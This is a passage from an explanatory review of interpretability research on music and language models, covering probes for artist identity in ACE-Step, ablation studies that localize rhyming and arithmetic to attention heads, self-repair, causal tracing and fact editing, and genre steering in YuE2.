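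Earlier work on music generators shows that researchers should probe the input too. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) tested the generators Jukebox and MusicGen for seven concepts, including notes, chords and tempo. They synthesized clips that isolated one concept at a time, and played each note on 92 instruments so that a probe couldn't rely on the sound of a particular one. The probes' average score was 0.984 for Jukebox and between 0.914 and 0.950 for the three sizes of MusicGen. But probes trained on standard measurements of the sound, which involve no trained model, averaged 0.936. The generators' clearest advantage was in time signatures, where Jukebox scored 1.000 and the measurements 0.833. Evidently, much of what the probes found in the generators was easy to read from the input sound. For the generators, Wei and colleagues also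 used probes with 512 hidden neurons, the kind that Hewitt and Liang found less selective.

In *Exploring the inner mechanisms of large generative music models*, Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues (2024) went beyond probing and intervened on MusicGen's components to see which contributed to particular instruments and genres. They reported that techniques developed for text have several shortcomings when applied to music.

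### From the lyrics to the audio

Vohra and colleagues chose 20 popular songs by each of 100 artists, 20 each from rock, pop, hip-hop, R&B and country. They masked the artists' own names in their lyrics. In the main experiment they gave the model only the lyrics, with no song description, tempo, key or reference recording.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy for 100 artists |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 0.01 |
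| Word counts of the lyrics | 0.085 |
| Token lists entering the lyric encoder | 0.153 |
| Lyric encoder, layer 5 | 0.361 |
| Lyric encoder, output | 0.344 |
| Keys and values in cross-attention | 0.292 |
| Generated audio | 0.109 |
| Original recordings | 0.449 |

The probe named the right artist for about 688 of the 2,000 songs, an accuracy of 0.344, compared with 20 by guessing. When the researchers shuffled the artist labels 1,000 times, accuracy stayed well below 0.344, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

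Accuracy rose through the first five layers of the encoder and then levelled off. The layers can make information about the artist easier to read, for instance by combining clues from several words into a pattern that a weighted sum can detect. They can't add information about who recorded the song, because the encoder computes everything from the lyrics.

Vohra and colleagues conclude that the model learned this pattern in training. That is likely, but they don't report two comparisons that would strengthen the case. The first is a probe of an encoder with random weights, which also mixes information from neighbouring words. The second is a data split that keeps songs from the same album together. If an album has a recurring theme, a probe fitted on some of its songs could recognize the others by that theme.

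Genre is a more obvious confounder, because a probe on the encoder's output identified it with an accuracy of 0.764. But choosing at random among the 20 artists in the correct genre would give the right artist only 5 per cent of the time. Vohra and colleagues also trained separate probes within each genre, and their accuracy ranged from 0.338 for country to 0.585 for hip-hop, with chance at 0.05. In hip-hop, word counts alone reached 0.403, so distinctive vocabulary explains much of the result there. In the other genres, the encoder's accuracy was more than twice that of word counts. Differences between the five broad genres therefore can't be the whole explanation, though subgenre or decade could still account for some of the success.

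The artist signal then passes into the generator. The artists easiest to identify at the encoder were mostly also the easiest to identify from the keys and values (correlation about 0.91). Before the first denoising step, the generator's audio activations are pure noise, and the probe's accuracy was exactly 0.01. Accuracy rose sharply in the first layers, as cross-attention brought in the lyrics, but was only 0.10 to 0.14 in the last layers.

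To test the finished songs, the researchers trained a probe on the output of MuQ-MuLan, a separate network that summarizes audio as a list of numbers. Its accuracy was 0.109, about a quarter of what the same method achieved on the original recordings. Within genres, accuracy ranged from 0.128 for pop to 0.208 for rock, again with chance at 0.05. With another audio network, CLAP, accuracy on the same songs was only 0.043. Because accuracy depends on the audio network as well as the songs, the drop from 0.344 to 0.109 doesn't measure how much of the artist signal was lost.

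Vohra and colleagues argue that the artist information must be in the sound, because neither audio network receives the lyrics as text. They are right, but the sound includes the lyrics being sung. Every song was set to last 180 seconds, so a long lyric may have led to faster singing or shorter instrumental passages. A probe could use these cues to identify a wordy songwriter even if the song didn't otherwise resemble the songwriter's work.

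### What an author writes about and how

Vohra and colleagues define artist identity as the artist label associated with a song's lyrics, and they make no assumption about how it relates to the sound. The label refers to the performer, who may not have written the lyrics. Even when the performer did write them, their subject can identify the writer as well as their style can. A probe might learn that songs about trains and biblical prophets are often Dylan's without detecting anything about how he writes.

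Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, state the distinction precisely. Each author *a* has a content distribution *C*ₐ(*c*), which says how likely the author is to write about *c*, and an expression distribution *S*ₐ(*t* | *c*), which says how likely the author is to express that content as the text *t*. They identify style with the expression distribution. A reader sees only texts, whose probabilities combine the two:

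*T*ₐ(*t*) = Σ_c *C*ₐ(*c*) *S*ₐ(*t* | *c*)

A classifier trained to name the author can use any difference between the *T*ₐ, whatever its source. Suppose two songwriters express everything in the same way, but one writes about trains in 80 per cent of her songs and the other in 20 per cent of his. A classifier that attributes every train song to her and every other song to him will be right 80 per cent of the time, even though their styles are identical.

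To see how much this matters in real text, Wang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite passages as plain factual statements, keeping names and events but removing as much of the author's style as possible. They then used a classifier to identify the authors.

| Texts | Authors | Original passages | Plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 80.4% | 52.8% |
| Blogs | 50 | 83.8% | 33.7% |
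| Literature | 30 | 82.3% | 27.2% |

Random guessing would be right about 2 per cent of the time with 50 authors and 3 per cent with 30. Some traces of style may have survived the rewriting, so the last column isn't a pure measure of content. But the classifier was trained on ordinary passages, with a procedure meant to make it rely less on content. A classifier trained on plain statements might well have done better. Wang and colleagues also made sure that no book had passages in both the training and test data, much like keeping all of an album's songs in one set.

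That procedure first trains a small set of additional weights on the plain statements and extracts from those weights the directions in activation space that matter most for content. It then removes those directions from the activations while the model learns to recognize authors. If the columns of *V* are perpendicular, unit-length content directions, each list of activations *x* becomes *x* − *VV*ᵀ*x*. On the news texts, accuracy was 67.3 per cent with ordinary training and 80.4 per cent with this procedure.

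The gain depended on a warm-up stage in which the model learned from the unaltered passages, so it doesn't establish that the procedure isolates style. Without the warm-up, accuracy on all three kinds of text was slightly lower than with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues say that topical cues can help attribution, and they describe style and content as only partly separable in a model's activations.

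A model can also appear to imitate a style when it is copying text. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six language models to imitate writers of product reviews. They counted an imitation as successful if a network trained to compare authorship placed it close enough to the person's real writing. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to be the best mimic, but it reused sentences and phrases from the sample texts far more than human authors reuse their own.

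The ACE-Step experiment goes further, since it used the artists' own lyrics. Its results are evidence that the model's activations distinguish existing lyrics by artist. They don't show whether the activations would also distinguish new lyrics written in an artist's style, which is what someone asking for an imitation of Dylan wants.

A generated song can also become more like the original song without sounding more like its artist. ACE-Step has an optional language model that writes a description of the song from its lyrics. When Vohra and colleagues switched it on, software for recognizing cover versions ranked the original among the ten closest of 2,000 recordings for 5.5 per cent of songs, up from 2.2 per cent. But the artist probe's accuracy on the audio fell slightly, from 0.109 to 0.101.

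### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Artists become harder to identify from the generator's later layers, but the reason is unclear. Vohra and colleagues suggest that the model may convert information about the artist into acoustic structure, represent it nonlinearly, or discard it.

Accuracy can also drop because of how the probe works. When the optional language model is on, ACE-Step joins the description's token lists to those from the lyric encoder. Artist accuracy fell from 0.344 just before this step to 0.085 just after it. Joining two sequences doesn't delete anything from either, so the artist information was presumably still there. Vohra and colleagues suggest that the probe's averaging step, which now mixed the lyrics with the description, probably caused the drop.

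A probe's high accuracy can also mislead, because the model may not use the information the probe reads. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show this in a small vision model trained to count the objects in an image. The model divides the image into patches and gives its answer from a separate summary token. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from a single patch containing an object. But replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though the probe read the count poorly.

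Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention moves count information from the patches to the summary token in the middle layers. By the final layers, the patches still contain the count, but the model no longer uses it. If ACE-Step works similarly, a probe might identify Dylan most accurately in a part of the model that has little effect on the song.

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, it may combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the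 model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both of two longer lists reversed the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6 per cent, and removing random features reversed 1 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues selected the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller: removing the shared features reversed 12.2 per cent and removing the probe-only features reversed 8.5 per cent. Features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but a feature's weight in the probe was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

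Vohra and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal test of this kind. One such test would be to change the artist signal inside ACE-Step, for example by steering, keep the lyrics the same, and check whether the song then sounds like another artist.

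## What removing parts of a network shows about where a capability sits

Another causal test is ablation, which means switching off a component. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on an unrelated text. The choice of method can affect the result. Later layers probably never received all zeros from that component during training, so zeros may disrupt them in ways that have little to do with the missing information.

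Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a model might write one song like Dylan and another like Cole Porter. Copying a head's output from the Porter run into the Dylan run tests whether the Dylan imitation depends on that head's original output. Copying the head's output from the Dylan run into the Porter run tests whether that output is enough to make the song sound like Dylan even though the prompt asks for Porter.

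### When need and sufficiency come apart

The two tests can give opposite results. If either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce Dylan's style, removing A changes nothing, but copying A's output into the Porter run produces the style. If the later layers produce the style only when both heads signal Dylan, removing A eliminates the style, but copying A's output alone does not produce it.

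| Arrangement | Remove A from the Dylan run | Copy only A into the Porter run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Style remains | Style appears |
| The style needs both heads | Style disappears | No change |

Researchers can make the opposite mistake with a part that most capabilities need. If almost everything the model writes depends on head C, a researcher who tests only Dylan songs might call it the Dylan head, and another who tests only arithmetic might call it the arithmetic head with equally good evidence. They would discover the mistake only by testing several capabilities on the same altered model.

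Redundant heads are harder to detect because a researcher has to remove them together. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and testing every pair on a long benchmark would take a great deal of computation.

### Removing many heads at random

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, present the strongest evidence so far that some capabilities depend on a few components. They removed attention heads from six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and tested the models on mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming.

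An obvious way to search is to remove each head in turn, leave out the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeat. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, finding five heads this way takes 5,120 rounds of testing. Bair and colleagues instead removed many randomly chosen heads at once and worked out afterwards which of them had mattered. They treated the results as a system of linear equations,

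*y* = Φ*x* + *ε*.

The list *y* contains the model's score in each test run. Φ is a table with one row per run and one column per head. Each entry is 1 if the run removed that head and 0 if it didn't. The unknown list *x* gives the effect of removing each head, and *ε* covers everything else, including interactions between heads.

With 100 runs and 1,024 unknown effects, infinitely many lists *x* fit the scores. To choose one, the researchers used Lasso, a regression method that minimizes

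(1/2*M*) ‖*y* − *β*₀ − Φ*x*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ |*x*ⱼ|,

where *M* is the number of runs and *β*₀ the baseline score. The first term penalizes a poor fit. The second penalizes every nonzero effect, so most effects come out as exactly zero, and the heads with the most negative effects are the candidates. This is compressed sensing again, with heads in place of features. The number of runs it needs is roughly proportional to *k* log(*N*/*k*), which is about 27 if *k* = 5 of *N* = 1,024 heads matter.

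On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 7B lost the most. Removing five heads cut its accuracy from 82.6 to 22.1 per cent. The paper's summary calls this a degradation of "up to 60%", meaning percentage points. The model's average on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point.

Several checks support the result for mathematics. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the selected heads lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0. Mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average instead of zero, still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the zeros themselves don't explain much of the loss. Removing heads found with GSM8K also lowered performance on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Two heads accounted for most of the damage, and another research group had already linked both to arithmetic by a different method.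 One tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. Such independent agreement is rare in interpretability, and it makes these two heads a convincing case of localization.

### Five heads and the ability to rhyme

Of the four capabilities, rhyming is the closest to imitating a songwriter. The rhyming test has 113 prompts with easy and difficult words, and the researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to help recognize correct answers. The following percentages are averages over three searches.

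| Model | Rhyming, intact | Rhyming, five heads removed | Points lost on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.6 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.3 | 47.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 29.2 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.9 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.6 | 26.5 | 2.6 |

Every model got much worse at rhyming and only slightly worse at the general benchmarks, as one would expect if a few heads mattered especially for rhyme. But the size of the effect is uncertain. For Llama 3.2 3B, the loss was 20.1 points, with a standard deviation of 16.3 across searches. The researchers also chose the heads using 50 of the 113 prompts and reported results on all 113, which probably makes the losses somewhat larger than they would be on new prompts. Their control with random heads covered mathematics, programming and the general benchmarks, but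 not rhyming.

The general benchmarks test knowledge, reading and common sense, none of which depends much on how words sound. A head that helps the model represent pronunciation would therefore look specific to rhyme, even if puns and syllable counts also relied on it. The average score can also obscure a large drop on one benchmark. Most of Qwen 2.5 7B's drop comes from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage. Its accuracy there fell from 80.4 to 70.5 per cent.

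In Llama 3.1 8B, a single head in the first layer accounts for much of the effect. Removing it alone lowered rhyming from 65.5 to 46.9 per cent and the general average by 0.2 points. All four search methods that Bair and colleagues compared ranked this head first. A first-layer head works directly on the lists of numbers the model stores for its tokens, so it is unlikely to find the rhyme by itself. It may combine the fragments of a word into something later layers can use to find a rhyme.

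The slow search and the best version of the random method each produced a list of five heads, but only the first-layer head appears on both. Removing the five heads from the slow search lowered accuracy by 59.3 points, to about 6 per cent. In the same comparison, removing the five from the random method lowered it by 34.5 points. Rhyming in this model evidently depends on more than five heads, and the search method partly determines which ones are listed as the top five.

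Bair and colleagues also say that larger models show stronger localization. The rhyming results don't support this, since the smallest Llama model lost the most. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B lost more points than the 1B model, but it started with a higher score. The 1B model lost a larger share of its original score.

### What the method leaves out

Some of the heads the searches found were important for much more than one task. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one second-layer head reduced the GSM8K score from 78.5 to 1.2 per cent, a programming test score from 58.4 to zero, and the general average by 37.9 points. The altered model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning over and over, and it answered every problem in one programming test with the same function for checking prime numbers. This head is a real counterpart to head C in the invented example. Bair and colleagues called such heads universal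 and left them out of their task-specific lists.

Removing this head raised the rhyming score by 0.8 points, so "universal" is slightly too strong. Perhaps giving a short answer with a rhyming word depends less on the head than writing a page of reasoning does. Writing a long song in Dylan's style might well depend on it.

Other heads were specific to the form of a question. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing one first-layer head cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 60.4 to 23.7 per cent, about what guessing would give. Scores on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity also collapsed, while mathematics, programming and rhyming hardly changed. The researchers interpret the head as helping with knowledge questions in multiple-choice form. Testing only the biology questions could have suggested instead that it held the model's knowledge of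 biology.

Even a truly task-specific head is necessary for its task but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, performance was quite poor, whereas OpenAI's small circuit for closing quotation marks passed this test. The experiments also left the feed-forward blocks intact, and those contain most of a model's weights. A model's knowledge of which words rhyme could be mostly in these blocks, with the heads supplying the word to be matched. Other researchers have removed different parts, as in ablations of the music generator YuE2, or have deleted low-rank pieces of weight matrices (pieces built from a few directions) to remove a capability.

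The equation holds only if just a few heads matter and their effects add up. The effects of redundant heads don't add up. For rhyming in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used 100 runs and removed 5 per cent of the heads in each, so a given head was missing from about five runs. Two given heads would both be missing from about one run in 400, so most redundant pairs would never be missing together, and the regression would give both heads an effect near zero.

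The paper's comparison of search methods provides some evidence against additivity. If effects simply added up, the five heads whose removal did the most damage individually would also be the most damaging set of five to remove. But removing them together lowered rhyming by 43.4 points, while the slow search, which retested the remaining heads after each removal, found a set of five that lowered it by 59.3. Noise may explain part of the gap, but some interaction between heads seems likely, and removing one head may have made another more important.

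### Self-repair

Interaction of this kind can occur during a single run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the final score of the predicted token, and its total effect, which is how much that score falls when resample ablation removes the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

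This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, though the compensation is usually only partial. They were surprised to find it in a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so encourages a network to develop backups.

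Late feed-forward blocks also compensated for ablation. In the intact model, they often lowered the score of the most likely token. When ablation reduced how much an earlier layer raised that score, these blocks lowered it by less, so they apparently compensated without being backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar effects when they removed single heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

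self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several families of models, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The amount varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

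Some self-repair is a matter of simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after ablation, the change in the correct token's score is

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

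If the original score is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The rescaling recovers 0.19 of the lost 0.5, although no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

The kind of ablation affects how often this amplification increases. On the tokens where one head in a small model contributed most, removing the head increased the amplification 91 per cent of the time with resample ablation and every time with zero ablation. Researchers may therefore see more self-repair simply because they used zero ablation.

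Self-repair makes negative results from ablation hard to interpret, because a head that seems unnecessary may have a substitute. Positive results are more secure, because the drop in performance remains after any compensation. In the experiments of Bair and colleagues, the heads whose removal lowered accuracy most were those for which the rest of the model compensated least, and they aren't necessarily the ones that contribute most in a normal run.

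### Heads whose removal helps

If a head interferes with a task, removing it should raise the score. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. For each model and task, they removed each head separately, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing all 175 combinations of one to three of these. They chose the best combination, then tested it on examples not used in the search.

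Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent. The others ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 points, and some are too small to mean much individually. For example, SmolLM3's gain in programming was only 8 more correct answers out of 500. But twelve gains out of twelve on separate test data would be hard to explain by chance.

SmolLM3 could evidently do arithmetic better than its original score indicated. It already had the weights needed for the additional correct answers, but the removed heads somehow interfered. For the same reason, a model that imitates Dylan poorly may already have most of what it needs to imitate him better.

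Nguyen and colleagues use a toy network with three heads and two tasks to offer a possible explanation for why training leaves harmful heads in place. Both tasks contain the same input feature. The correct answer to the first task does not depend on it, while the answer to the second depends on it with weight *a*. The feature doesn't distinguish the tasks, so the network has to give it the same weight *w* in both. The resulting errors are *w*² on the first task and (*w* − *a*)² on the second, and their sum is smallest at *w* = *a*/2, where each error is *a*²/4.

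Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if training starts from very small random weights, each feature ends up almost entirely in one head. Besides the shared feature, the network has two others, one useful for each task. With probability (2/3)² = 4/9, neither is in the same head as the shared feature. Training had set *w* to the best compromise between the tasks, and in this case removing the shared feature's head changes *w* to zero. The first task's error falls from *a*²/4 to zero, but the second task's rises from *a*²/4 to *a*².

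The proof is for a very simplified network, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the same conflict explains the gains in real models. Their main results give only the score on the task they were trying to improve. To show that arithmetic conflicts with something else in SmolLM3, one would have to find the task that got worse.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The dispute over localization has been sharpest for simple facts, because researchers can test a claim about where a fact is by trying to change it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of patching called causal tracing. It uses three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle":

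1. In the clean run, the researchers record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token lists for "Space Needle", so that the model usually fails to predict "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy back the clean activations at one position and layer.

The effect of that position and layer is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means that restoring those activations is enough to recover much of the answer's probability, even though the rest of the input remains noisy.

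Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the feed-forward blocks' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention blocks' contribution recovered 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that later attention heads copy the result to the position where the model predicts the answer.

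To test this in the weights, they treated the outgoing weights of a feed-forward block as a memory. The block's neurons produce a pattern *k* when the model reads "Space Needle", and the weight matrix *W* turns this pattern into an output *Wk* that helps produce "Seattle". Their editing method, ROME, first finds an output *v* that would produce, say, "Paris". It then replaces *W* by

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

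Multiplying the new matrix by *k* cancels everything except *v*, so the block now gives the new answer for the Space Needle. The matrix *C* describes which patterns are common in ordinary text and helps keep the edit from disturbing other facts. On one standard test, 99.8 per cent of the edits succeeded.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the strength of the causal tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well a fact can be edited there, so the success of ROME is weak evidence that causal tracing had found where the facts were. The study traced 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J knew, then edited each one at various layers. If facts were easiest to change where the tracing effect is strongest, the two measurements would be positively correlated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to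 zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. Its average success was above 96 per cent at every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

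Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to find where activations carry factual information. They explain the mismatch by writing that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The residual stream accumulates information layer by layer, so a strong edit in one layer can override what several others have added. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited weights can control the answer, but not that they held it before. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of those layers doesn't show which of them originally stored the fact.

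The evidence came from short English prompts and two models of modest size, but later work mostly agrees with it. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at a single fixed layer. In most of their tests on three models, the fixed layer was almost as good. On WikiBio, a set of biographical facts that was hardest for the fixed layer, its accuracy was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL and 0.85 with Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 for layers chosen by causal tracing. A good layer for editing seems to depend mainly on the model and much less on where a particular fact is located.

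The location found by tracing can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three sentences, which pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but a fact with one fixed location shouldn't move by eight layers when someone rephrases the question. Additional training can also move the peak, which in *Moir* (2026) shifts from layer 8 to layer 14 after the language model Qwen3 is trained to follow instructions. The paper still uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit.

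Tracing may still be a good guide to editing in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that generate text by filling in hidden tokens. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream continued to work well in layers where the tracing effects had declined. Ablation and a gradient-based method agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the poor match in Dream wasn't due to a faulty measurement of where recall occurs.

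Even tracing may not find a single location for knowledge more complicated than one fact. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules that a model could express as a formula, describe in words or apply to an instance. In GPT-J, the effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for instances in layers 13 to 15. A songwriter's style is probably more like a rule than a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. A researcher who located a model's ability to describe Dylan's style might still have to look elsewhere for its ability to write a verse in that style.

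## Which components of a music generator produce a musical style

Vohra and colleagues left causal tests to later work. One such test is steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it generates and check how the output changes. Researchers have steered music generators towards genres, composers and chords, and in one case tried to find the neurons and attention heads that produce a genre.

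### Pushing activations towards a style

To find a direction for a style, researchers usually run a model on prompts that ask for the style and on similar prompts that don't, and take the difference between the average activations. If *v* is this difference at some layer, steering replaces the activations *h* at that layer by

*h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength of the push.

The three styles packed into two neurons show why adding the difference between two styles' directions works better than adding one style's direction. Suppose a model is writing like Bach, with activations (−0.5, 0.87). Adding Dylan's direction, (1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.87), which produces half Dylan and half Bach in the next layer. Adding Dylan's direction minus Bach's, (1.5, −0.87), gives (1, 0), which is Dylan alone.

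*Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (2025) applied activation steering to the residual stream of MusicGen and reported better control of genre in automatic and listening tests. This result shows that later layers respond to the steering direction, but not which components normally write that direction into the stream.

### When the style enters the song

In *Music Circuit*, Yu, Ma and Xia (2026) looked for the components that produce a musical style in YuE2, an open model that sets lyrics to music in three stages. YuE2 first writes a melody in ABC notation, a text format for scores that starts with a header giving the key, metre and tempo. It then generates music tokens, a compressed code for the audio, and finally renders the tokens as sound. A style tag, a short text describing the genre, can influence every stage.

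The researchers had a language model write 128 short lyrics, then used YuE2 to set each one to music in five genres: pop, metal, funk, blues and country. They kept a lyric only if two automatic judges both recognized the intended genre in all five versions. The judges were CLAP, which scores how well a recording matches a description, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers used 54 of the remaining 69 lyrics to find the style directions and the other 15 to test them.

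To find out which stage matters most, Yu and colleagues removed the tag from each stage in all eight combinations and measured the genre of the finished song with CLAP. The effect of tagging one stage depends on whether the others also have the tag, so they calculated each stage's Shapley value, a weighted average of its effects:

⅓ × (effect when neither other stage has the tag) + ⅙ × (effect when only one of them has it) + ⅙ × (effect when only the other has it) + ⅓ × (effect when both have it).

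With these weights, the three values add up to the full effect of the tag. Score planning accounted for 76 per cent of that effect, the music tokens for 23 per cent and rendering for almost nothing. These figures leave out pop, which YuE2 tends to write anyway.

Yu and colleagues also tried using the tag only while the model wrote the score. CLAP then recognized the target genre in 115 of 216 songs, compared with 6 when no stage had the tag. Results by genre ranged from 39 of 54 songs for country to 9 of 54 for funk.

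The score can convey so much because YuE2 often reuses the same settings within a genre. It wrote 51 of the 69 metal songs in D♯ minor and 59 of the 69 blues songs in G minor, and it used 6/8 time only for blues. Key, tempo and metre alone identify the genre of 77.1 per cent of the songs, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. Much of what the experiment traces to score planning may therefore be the choice of a few settings, which would do little to distinguish one country singer from another.

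The experiment shows at which stage of generation the tag has its effect, but not which weights are responsible, because the same branch of YuE2 generates both the score and the music tokens.

### A direction that changes as the score is written

The researchers next looked for genre directions at successive positions in the score. For genre *s* at a given layer and position, the direction is

*d*ₛ ∝ Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ,ₛ − *h̄*ᵢ),

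where *h*ᵢ,ₛ is the residual stream for lyric *i* in genre *s* and *h̄*ᵢ is its average over the five versions of that lyric. Subtracting the average removes most of what the versions have in common, chiefly the words.

Yu and colleagues calculated these directions after 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens. A simple classifier fitted at one position nearly always beat chance at identifying the genre of test songs at that position. But a classifier fitted at the start of the score was right only 21.5 per cent of the time when applied after 256 tokens, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

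The directions differ accordingly. In the last layer, the direction at the start of the score is nearly orthogonal to all the later ones. Only the directions after 128 and 256 tokens are clearly similar to each other, with a cosine similarity of about 0.57.

The components change too. At each position, the researchers ranked neurons and heads by how much they add to the stream along that position's direction, then compared the top-ranked ones across positions. The neurons selected at the start barely overlap with those selected later, and the heads overlap about as much as random selections would. Noise probably doesn't explain the difference in neurons, because repeating the selection at the start of the score gave mostly the same ones.

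Yu and colleagues conclude that style is a dynamic representation that changes as the model generates a score. The measurements support a changing pattern, but part of the change may come from the music already written. At the start of the score, the five versions of a song differ only in their tags. After 128 tokens, they also differ in key, metre and notes, so a direction calculated there reflects those differences as well as the tag. The model also predicts different kinds of token at different positions. "Metal" may correspond to a higher probability of D♯ minor when the next token is a key, and of certain rhythms when it is a note. These effects need not come from a single representation of metal that changes over time.

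### Weighting the positions that matter

To steer the whole score with one direction per genre, the researchers had to combine the positions. An equal average would give a lot of weight to formatting, which is much the same in every genre. They therefore weighted each position by how much the tag changes the model's prediction there, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of token *x* with the tag and *Q*(*x*) is its probability without the tag,

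KL = Σₓ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

The divergence is zero if the tag makes no difference. Suppose there are only two possible keys, and the metal tag raises the probability of D♯ minor from 0.1 to 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76. If the tag changes the probabilities of two notes from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each, the divergence is only 0.02, so the choice of key gets 86 times as much weight.

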